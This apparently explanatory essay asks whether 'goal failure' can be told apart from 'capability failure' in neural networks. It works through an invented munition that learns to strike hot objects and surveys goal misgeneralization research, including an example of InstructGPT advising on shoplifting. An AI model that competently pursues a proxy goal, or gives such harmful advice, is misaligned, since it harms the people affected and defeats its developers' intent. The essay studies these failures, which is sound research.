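# Whether "goal failure" is well defined for learned systems without explicit objectives

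## What is a goal failure, and what would a system need in order to have one?

A goal failure is a harmful or unwanted result that comes from competent pursuit of the wrong outcome. Researchers in AI safety distinguish it from a capability failure, where the harm comes from a lack of skill, as when the system misperceives something, loses control or acts at random. For example, a better map would help a courier who gets lost, but not one who drives expertly to the wrong address.

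Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the contrast applies to neural networks, the kind of software behind most current AI. A courier can point to the address on the job sheet, but a trained network usually contains no comparable record of a goal, and its engineers often cannot tell what inside it, if anything, serves as one. The disagreement matters to armed forces that must certify weapons containing such networks, because they need to know which kinds of failure a test could reveal.

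### What training leaves in the network

Unlike ordinary software, which a programmer writes line by line, a neural network gets its behaviour from examples. It consists of layers of small processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when a network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Nobody hand-codes the patterns that the network comes to rely on, such as edges and shapes in an image.

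The algorithm needs a formula, called the training objective, to detect mistakes. The formula is either a loss, which measures error, or a reward, which measures success. In a simplified training step, the network receives an input and produces an output, and the formula turns the result into a number. The algorithm then estimates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would improve that number, and shifts the weight a little in the better direction. Many such steps produce a learned system, meaning one whose behaviour comes from parameters (here, the weights) that training has adjusted rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

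The training objective is a formula in the training software, and it need not be installed with the trained system. Engineers install the weights and the arithmetic that applies them in a car or a drone. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training has finished, the system's actions no longer depend on the training objective. They distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. They give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle because a human designer searched for an object that would do so, although the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

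Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a 2022 essay that systems trained with a common family of reward-based algorithms need not end up pursuing reward, contrary to what many people assume. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to success, so that they run again in similar situations. He also argues that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward as for reward itself. If the thing an agent must reach is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as reaching the right thing. His argument leaves open that some networks do come to pursue reward, and in 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked how language models' earlier training on text might make this more likely.

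Some learned systems come closer to having an explicit goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, which predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead and scores each prediction with a separate component, a reward model. An engineer can identify this component, but its contents are also learned weights, and Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet acquired.

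### A target that anyone can read

Older guided weapons have an explicit target, which the network lacks. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into one that steers itself to a set of coordinates after release. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*, crews can load the coordinates into the aircraft before takeoff and change them by hand before release, and the aircraft's sensors can also supply them. With satellite guidance, the bomb's circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs are expected to land, is 5 metres or less. Without satellite guidance, it is 30 metres or less for flights of up to 100 seconds.

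A JDAM's target coordinates are an explicit objective, meaning a goal written down in the running system where people can read and change it. If the bomb lands 200 metres from those coordinates because a fin jammed, that is a capability failure. Suppose instead that somebody mistyped a digit and entered the coordinates of a school, and the bomb lands within 5 metres of them. That is a goal failure, because the guidance worked but the objective was wrong. An investigator who has the stored coordinates can tell which kind of failure occurred by measuring the distance from there to the crater.

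### An invented munition

No such comparison is available for a weapon whose network maps camera images directly to steering commands. The following case is invented.

The example is an invented loitering munition. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) defines this kind of weapon as an unmanned aircraft with an explosive warhead, built to attack ground targets beyond the line of sight and able to stay in the air for an extended period before it strikes. Early models such as the Israeli Harpy, unveiled in the early 1990s, had radar installations among their intended targets, and the invented munition has the same task. Its developers train a single network in simulation, with a reward of 1 for hitting a radar vehicle and 0 for anything else. In the simulator, every radar vehicle has a hot generator running, so it is always the hottest object in view. The developers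 do not notice this. By the end of training, the munition hits its target nearly every time, and they approve it.

In the field, two things go wrong:

- **The cloud miss.** The munition enters thick cloud, veers off and hits an empty field at random.
- **The lorry strike.** In clear air the munition steers skilfully around a pylon and a line of trees and into a civilian lorry with a hot engine.

Ordinary usage calls the cloud miss a capability failure and the lorry strike a goal failure.

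Existing hardware makes the invented munition plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* covers a 2026 demonstration in which a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors carried a small learned vision model from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. The munition located targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and attacked, all in under 320 seconds and without needing outside communication. A pilot stood by, and people had set the mission parameters, including the type of vehicle to engage, so part of the objective was explicit. The invented munition has no such setting, which makes it a purer case of a system without an explicit objective than most real weapons are likely to be.

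### How the same training allows both targets

Both mishaps involve a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. The simulator had neither thick cloud nor a lorry hotter than everything else in view. The lorry strike also requires a further factor, which the following notation shows.

Write *R*<sub>radar</sub> for the reward that the developers used: 1 for a hit on a radar vehicle, 0 otherwise. Write *R*<sub>hot</sub> for a different reward, which pays 1 for a hit on the hottest object in view and 0 otherwise. On every simulated flight the radar vehicle is the hottest object, so

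*R*<sub>radar</sub> = *R*<sub>hot</sub>.

If the developers had used *R*<sub>hot</sub> by mistake, with the same starting weights and the same random choices, every adjustment would have been the same, and the finished network would have had identical weights. The reward therefore could not have steered training toward radar vehicles and away from hot objects. Hubinger and colleagues describe a parallel case in a maze where all the doors happen to be red. A system that learns to reach doors and a system that learns to reach red things score equally well there, and they behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

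*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case. Two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both perform well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given design and training method to favour some patterns over others. In the munition's case, training would likely favour heat, since a single bright patch in an infrared image is probably easier to detect than the outline of an antenna.

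Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the same thing in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. The error became much rarer when as few as 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Similarly, the system might have spared the lorry if a small share of the simulated radar vehicles had had cold generators, but the developers would have had to think of including them.

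### Why anyone separates the two failures

People usually distinguish goal failures from capability failures because they call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two learned parts: one predicts what each action will lead to, and the other scores the predicted results. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the scoring is biased, they can make matters worse because the system plans more competently toward the wrong thing. A sensor that sees through cloud would prevent the munition's cloud misses but might well lead it to strike more lorries.

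Competent errors can also do more damage than clumsy ones. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to do so by following an expert guide. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept losing points. Its score was clearly negative, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues something else under new conditions. The lorry strike is another example of this form of goal failure.

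### The puzzle

Nobody wrote "hot object" into the munition's network, and its memory doesn't contain those words or a coordinate that could stand in for them. We therefore need another reason to treat the lorry strike as more than an unusual error. A sceptic can say that the munition was seeking radar vehicles all along and mistook the lorry for one. Misperception counts as a lack of skill, so on this description the strike is a capability failure, like the cloud miss. The flight also fits a rival description, in which the munition was seeking hot objects and perceived the lorry accurately.

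The same ambiguity occurs outside weapons. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites a system that learned from its training images to treat tumours photographed with a ruler as malignant. On more varied images, such a system will fail to predict malignancy. It can be described as competent at finding rulers or as bad at finding cancer. The review concludes that goal failures and capability failures are often hard to distinguish in practice, and that a wrong goal may lead to a capability failure.

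There are two broad positions on this question. Critics hold that having a goal is observer-relative, meaning that a system has a goal only given some choice by whoever describes it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that measures of goal-directedness indicate only how well a formal model fits the system it models. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can read a goal into anything with outputs, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, so any judgment about whether a system has a goal depends on a prior choice about which goals are meaningful.

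Defenders answer that pursuit of an outcome has measurable effects on behaviour. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) measure two of these by degree: persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the same outcome from different starting points. Their example is a homing torpedo, which turns back toward its target ship after the noise of passing whales has drawn it away, and which finds the ship whether launched from the south or the west.

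### "Goal" and "failure"

The term "goal failure" raises two separate questions: whether the system is directed at anything, and by what standard the result is wrong. A munition that flies around a pylon and hits a radar vehicle is as much directed at something as the one that hits the lorry, but it has not failed. The cloud miss is a failure, but it shows no sign of direction.

To have a goal failure, a system must be directed at some outcome, and that outcome must be wrong by some standard. Researchers disagree about what being "directed" requires. Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally for whatever scores well on an objective it represents explicitly, while Shah and colleagues require only behaviour that amounts to doing some task well.

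The standard has to come from outside the network. A second team of developers might want a munition that hits the hottest object in view, and train it in the same simulator with *R*<sub>hot</sub>. Given the same random choices, they would get an identical network, and it would make the identical flight into the lorry. By their design aim, the munition would have worked. No examination of the weights or the flight path could reveal which team had built it, so even a perfect method for finding goals inside networks would not explain what "failure" means. Conversely, agreement that the lorry should not have been hit does not establish whether the network was pursuing hot objects or making a mistake.

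A system's behavior can be judged against several standards, including the reward formula, the developers' purpose, the operator's order and the law. US weapons policy uses the operators' intent. Its term "unintended engagement" covers the use of force against persons or objects that the operators did not intend to target, regardless of what goal, if any, the weapon was pursuing.

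## How do researchers define it, and do the definitions require an inner goal?

Later work on goal misgeneralization mostly builds on two definitions, one from Langosco and colleagues and one from Shah and colleagues. Both describe how a system behaves under new conditions, and neither requires the system to have an internal goal. The definitions differ in how they establish that the system is still competent.

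### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward the intended objective and the reward the agent appears to optimize the behavioural objective. The definition needs a test for whether an agent appears to optimize a reward, since otherwise any mistake could count as the pursuit of some odd goal. They took their test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

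That test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain the same object mechanically or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimizes. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is curved. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

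Their third example matters most for neural networks. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system that only reacts to its input can therefore count as an agent, whether or not anything inside it represents a goal.

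To run the test, an observer lists some possible goals and some possible devices and gives each one a weight. For every entry, the observer works out how probable the recorded path would be if that entry were true. The weighted average over the goals is the agent mixture, *p*<sub>agt</sub>, and the weighted average over the devices is the device mixture, *p*<sub>dev</sub>. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

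*P*(agent | path) = *p*<sub>agt</sub> / (*p*<sub>agt</sub> + *p*<sub>dev</sub>).

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system's reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths, *p*<sub>agt</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>. If the reward is low and the devices predict the paths better, they call it a capability failure.

Suppose the invented munition from the previous section makes five turns per flight, each left or right, and that a hot lorry and a cooler radar vehicle are both within range. The observer lists two possible goals, reaching the hottest object and reaching the radar vehicle, and assumes that a system with a goal takes the best turn for it 90% of the time. The observer also lists two devices without goals, one that turns at random and one that turns left 90% of the time, and gives all four possibilities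 equal weight.

On the flight into the lorry, all five turns were the best for reaching the lorry, two were also the best for reaching the radar vehicle, and three were left turns. If the goal is to reach the hottest object, this flight has a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59. If the goal is to reach the radar vehicle, the probability is 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.0008. In the cloud, three turns suited the lorry, two suited the radar vehicle and two were left turns.

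| | Lorry strike | Cloud miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: hottest object | 0.5905 | 0.0073 |
| Goal: radar vehicle | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| **Agent mixture** | 0.2957 | 0.0041 |
| Device: random turns | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| Device: mostly left turns | 0.0073 | 0.0008 |
| **Device mixture** | 0.0193 | 0.0160 |
| **Probability of an agent** | 0.94 | 0.20 |

With these lists, the lorry strike counts as goal misgeneralization and the cloud miss counts as a capability failure, which matches ordinary usage. The same calculation puts more than 99% of the weight among the goals on the hottest object.

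Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. The devices on their list reacted only to the square in front and the last move. The method overwhelmingly favoured the device description when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and favoured the agent description when it went straight to a balloon. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was so hard to get to. When it made a hundred random moves, the method gave a probability of 0.08 that it was an agent.

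### Four scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a similar 20-by-20 grid, with four types of path. The first came from the training conditions, where the target square never moved. In the second, the target had moved but the path still took the shortest route to the old square. The third imitated a system that had memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar starting point, it moved at random for up to 50 steps unless it crossed that route. The fourth always led to the target, wherever it was.

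| Type of path | −log *p*<sub>agt</sub> | −log *p*<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The middle columns hold negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction. In the last column, the paths to the wrong and right squares have the same probability, so only the reward distinguishes them.

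This evidence is weaker than it may look because the researchers generated the paths by rule, to resemble what they had seen trained networks do in mazes, rather than recording them from a trained network. Their list of goals also included every accessible square, so it already contained the wrong target. The result shows that the formula can separate clean examples of the two failures when the right answer is already on the observer's list.

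### What the trained networks did

The trained networks in the same paper played video games, and the researchers sorted their failures by outcome instead of computing the mixtures. In CoinRun, where an agent ran past a coin that had moved, they counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it reached the end of the level without the coin. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. The real agent touched it slightly more often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so it had not ignored the coin completely.

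It was also unclear whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The training method they used produces two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic is the part of the system that most resembles a stored objective, but the actor ran past the wall. An engineer who had inferred the system's goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

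A second game, Keys and Chests, shows a subtler error. The agent moves through a maze, earns reward only for opening chests and uses up one key per chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it has already collected. This last behaviour is difficult to classify because the agent was pursuing the wrong thing and had also mistaken a picture for a key it could collect.

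### Skills that remain

Shah and colleagues define the failure without mixtures. They first define a capability: a model is capable of a task in some setting if engineers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it amounts to doing some task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

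- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal calls for;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues state that the model need not have an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. Their definition does require that the model be able to do the intended task, a condition that the definition from Langosco and colleagues lacks. If the model could not have done the task, Shah and colleagues would call its error a capability failure, however purposeful it looked.

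Engineers could check whether the munition meets this condition by training the finished network a little longer, on flights with hot lorries and cold radar vehicles. If it hits radar vehicles reliably after a few hundred such flights, when an untrained network would need a million, it already had most of the skill, and the lorry strike was a goal failure. If it needs nearly as many flights as an untrained network, it had never learned to tell a radar vehicle from a lorry, and the strike was a capability failure. That second result would be some evidence for the sceptic's view that the munition merely mistook the lorry for its target.

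The experiment would not settle every case, because the definition has no threshold for "quickly". A network that needed a tenth as many flights as a fresh one would be a borderline case. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and hope that others will improve on it.

Because their definition does not depend on rewards or movement, it also covers language models. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering correctly. It could still do the arithmetic, and they describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

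Some agents' goals fall between the intended goal and the wrong one. In another of their games, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always around. In 200-step games, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, so it collected fewer apples. But it did not put shields above everything else, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

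They also discuss a case they could not classify. InstructGPT, a language model that its developers had tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. It may have misgeneralized from harmless questions to harmful ones. But the developers had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded this kind of answer. If so, the fault lay in the training objective, and the reply would not be goal misgeneralization.

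### The observer's lists can change the result

The worked example for the munition left out an obvious device, one that turns toward the brightest patch in the camera image. Like the thermostat's rule, this device simply reacts to an input, and it predicts the lorry strike exactly as well as the goal of reaching the hottest object does. Adding it to the other two devices raises *p*<sub>dev</sub> from 0.0193 to 0.2097 and lowers the probability of an agent from 0.94 to 0.59. If it is the only device on the list, *p*<sub>dev</sub> is 0.5905 and the probability of an agent is 0.33. The flight then no longer meets the definition of goal misgeneralization, although nothing about the munition has changed.

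Orseau and colleagues report a similar reversal. On one of their paths, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. When the list allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description had a negative logarithm of 30.3, against 64.5 for the devices, where lower is better. When each agent had to keep a single goal, the agent figure rose to 92.1, and the devices became the better description. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on which agents the list allows, and they call it a subjective probability.

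An observer might avoid choosing a list of devices by including every device that a computer program could describe. Orseau and colleagues consider such a list, with more weight on shorter programs. These initial weights matter less as evidence builds up. But some of the programs work out the best action for a goal and then take it, so for any behaviour that an agent description predicts, some device predicts it too, with a program that is somewhat longer by a fixed amount. Also penalizing slow programs greatly reduces this problem, but the observer still has to choose the weighting.

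Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for a large set of objectives, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in complex environments. Testers could at least settle their lists before seeing any flights, which would stop them from choosing devices afterwards to get the result they want, but the result would still hold only for those lists.

### Later definitions

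More recent definitions leave out the comparison between agents and devices. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) begins with two reward functions that the researcher specifies in advance, a true goal and a proxy goal. A situation is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can substantially reduce the true reward. Goal misgeneralization becomes a risk when such situations are rare in training and common in use.

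They prove a result about when distinguishing situations are too rare. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training situations are distinguishing, and that training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training can end with a system that pursues the proxy everywhere, because the system loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing situation, and so at most α on average. If 1% of the munition's simulated flights had included a lorry hotter than the radar vehicle, and the developers had accepted any network within 2% of the best score, a network that always flew at the hottest object could still have passed.

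Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in two kinds of maze, one of them a version of Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

They also scored the mice on the proxy goal, to check that low scores on the true goal did not come from incompetence. Mice that did badly on the true goal did well on the proxy. This check is much simpler than computing mixtures over devices, but it works only if the tester has already guessed the proxy.

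*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest formal definition. An agent misgeneralizes if its behaviour is optimal for the training objective under the training conditions, but under new conditions is optimal for some other objective and very poor by the training one. Real networks are rarely exactly optimal, so this part of the definition is strict. But the other objective can be anything, including one that gives every outcome the same score. All behaviour is optimal for that objective, so the definition, read literally, would also cover the munition lost in cloud. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues build on the definition avoids this problem because it concerns only objectives whose pursuit would sometimes do very badly by the training objective. Shah and colleagues guard against it by requiring a non-trivial task on which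 the system does nearly as well as possible.

None of these definitions refers to the contents of the network, but the language used to discuss them often does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe goal misgeneralization as an AI that "learns a goal that appears correct during training" but later turns out to be wrong. Readers could easily take this as a claim about something inside the system, which the CoinRun result does not establish. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can happen in a system that does no internal search for ways to meet an objective, and that their experiments do not show such a search.

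### Wrong goals that look like incompetence

The classifier that judged tumours by the rulers in the photographs is hard to fit into these definitions. Langosco and colleagues limit theirs to systems that act in an environment, where capability roughly means understanding how the environment responds and the goal corresponds to a reward. A classifier only labels pictures, and they accept that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in that case. The tuning test from Shah and colleagues could still apply: if brief training on photographs without rulers made the classifier good at recognizing cancer, it already had the skill but was not using it.

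Without such a test, the error might look like plain incompetence. In a clinic that never includes rulers in its photographs, a classifier that relies on them would probably call nearly every tumour benign, and nobody could tell from its answers that it had learned to detect rulers. Similarly, a munition that seeks hot objects might wander over a field with nothing hot in it much as it did in the cloud. We can see a system competently pursuing a wrong goal only when the thing it pursues is present, so the same network can look misdirected in one test and unskilled in another. Shah and colleagues accept this, since their definition ties goals to the environment and allows a system to have different goals in different settings.

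The two failures can also share a remedy. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining future situations and aiming for them. In a gridworld with a sword, a shield and a monster, about 3% of one agent's imagined targets could not exist, and about 5% could exist but could not be reached from where the agent was. Zhao added a component that learns to estimate whether the agent can reach a target and rejects the target if not. Across 20 training runs, the agents chose impossible or unreachable targets less often and did better on new tasks.

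Zhao argues that this reduces both capability failures and goal failures. An agent needs to know its environment and its own abilities to judge whether a target is reachable, so better judgment is a gain in capability. Better judgment also keeps the agent from committing to a bad target. The claim rests on argument, because the experiments did not count the two kinds of failure separately. Zhao also uses "goal" to mean an intermediate target, while the final task stays correct throughout. Someone who reserves the word for the final outcome could call all of these errors capability failures.

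A similar overlap appears in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who tested training methods that look for the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and make it practise those more often. Other researchers had promoted these methods partly to make agents more capable in unfamiliar conditions. In most of the mazes, the methods also prevented goal misgeneralization at shares of distinguishing levels where ordinary training failed.

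The two failures can share a remedy and still be different. One courier might get lost because he cannot read the street signs, while another misreads the job sheet and drives expertly to the wrong address. Poor eyesight causes both failures and glasses would help both couriers, but only the second has a goal failure. The overlap does weaken one practical reason for the distinction, that each failure needs its own repair. Engineers who agree that a system competently pursued the wrong outcome still have to find out why before they know what to fix.

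## Can behaviour alone separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill?

The sceptic explains the lorry strike by saying that the munition sought radar vehicles and mistook the lorry for one. The same kind of explanation can be given for any error by any system. A system's behaviour depends on both its goal and its skill, so an observer who sees only the behaviour can explain it by changing what they assume about either one. Further observation can't show which explanation is right unless the observer also assumes something about the system's skill, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

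### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a system's goal from its behaviour. It starts with a system that already behaves well and looks for the reward its behaviour would maximize, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and trains a system to earn it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the whole set of rewards that could explain a given behaviour.

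Their condition concerns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A policy is optimal for a reward if no switch to another action would raise the total reward that the system can expect. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0.

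Here *R* lists the reward for each situation. *P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>a</sub> give the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy and under action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If *R* is zero everywhere, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies. Doubling *R* or adding the same amount to every situation does not change which policies satisfy it, and Amin and Singh regard such rescaling as harmless. Other ambiguities matter more. For example, a flight into a hot lorry fits a reward for lorries, a reward for hot objects, and a reward for both lorries and radar vehicles that is higher for lorries.

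### Planner and reward

The condition above assumes that the system chooses optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. The paper is about people, who make systematic mistakes, but its central argument applies to any system that turns inputs into actions.

They divide the source of behaviour into a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the system's skill and all of its errors. The observed policy π is the planner applied to the reward:

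*p*(*R*) = π.

They then assume the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. Even so, for any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, π. To prove this, they take a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. That planner fits a reward for hitting radar vehicles as well as it fits one for hitting empty fields.

More natural planners fit too. The munition's flights into hot lorries could come from any of these pairs:

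- a competent planner, with a reward for hitting hot objects;
- a planner that takes hot objects for radar vehicles, with a reward for hitting radar vehicles;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with a penalty for hitting hot objects.

The strike is a goal failure if the planner is competent and a capability failure if the planner misidentifies its target. The inverted planner differs from the competent one only by two minus signs that cancel, one on the planner and one on the reward, even though it sounds absurd.

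Preferring the simplest explanation does not tell an observer which pair of planner and reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero, is almost exactly that short, because it consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. So is a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the system does. A tester who used simplicity to reject the planner that misidentifies its target would have to rate these empty explanations at least as highly as any sensible one.

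Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation would usually be longer than the empty ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large they are. This is most convincing for people. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's goals and errors would have to include this. But a network with one crude error might have a short sensible explanation. Simplicity would still not separate a reward from its negative, since reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length.

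People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to err, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. A tester who judges a weapon's network needs similar assumptions, but has less reason to trust the ones that work for people.

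### Ninety-five lorries in a hundred

Suppose that a tester repeatedly offers the munition a hot lorry and a cooler radar vehicle, placed at random on the left or right, and it hits the lorry in 95% of trials. A common model of such choices, the softmax rule, gives each option a score and picks higher-scoring options more often. If the scores are *s*<sub>L</sub> for the lorry and *s*<sub>R</sub> for the radar vehicle, then

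*P*(lorry) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>)</sup>).

Setting this to 0.95 gives

*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub> = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

This number is a scaled preference, the strength of the preference multiplied by how consistently the munition acts on it. A preference of 1 with a consistency of 2.94 gives the same choices as a preference of 2.94 with a consistency of 1.

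Now suppose instead that the munition always flies at whatever it identifies as the radar vehicle, but confuses the two objects in 95% of trials. It also hits the lorry 95% of the time. If the trials are independent, both accounts give *k* lorry strikes in *n* trials the same probability,

(*n* choose *k*) × 0.95<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.05<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>.

The evidence favours neither account after ten trials, and it still favours neither after ten million. Further trials only measure the 95% more precisely.

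The trials rule out the explanation that the munition could not tell the two objects apart, because it would then have hit the lorry about half the time. It hit the lorry 95% of the time, so it must have responded consistently to some difference between them. The sceptic therefore has to claim that the munition made a consistent mistake, such as treating heat as the sign of a radar vehicle.

The tester can learn more by changing the scene. The table gives the share of trials in which the munition would hit the lorry under each of four explanations. In the "swapped" scene, the lorry is now cool and the radar vehicle hot. In the "marked" scene, the lorry is hot again, but both objects carry signs that make them impossible to confuse.

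| Explanation | Original scene | Swapped | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues lorries | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Pursues hot objects | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Pursues radar vehicles, misled by heat | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Pursues radar vehicles, misled by shape | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Swapping the objects' temperatures shows whether heat or shape determines the munition's choice. This separates a munition that pursues lorries from one that mistakes hot objects for radar vehicles. It doesn't separate the second from a munition that pursues hot objects, because those two give the same results before and after the swap. Marking the objects does, because clear signs correct a mistake but don't change a preference. Reversing the scene left to right, or approaching from the north instead of the south, separates none of the four.

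The marking test is harder to run than the table suggests. A network that never saw a painted sign in training cannot interpret one, so if the munition kept hitting the lorry, it might be pursuing hot objects or it might be unable to read the sign. Training it to read signs could change what it pursues.

The tester could instead use a feature the network may already recognize, such as a raised antenna seen at close range in clear air. If the munition reliably chose the object with the antenna when both were equally warm, it could evidently recognize antennas. A sceptic could reply that a hot engine nearby disrupts this ability. To reject that reply, the tester has to assume that a skill shown in one scene is also available in a slightly different one.

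### Choosing the test environments

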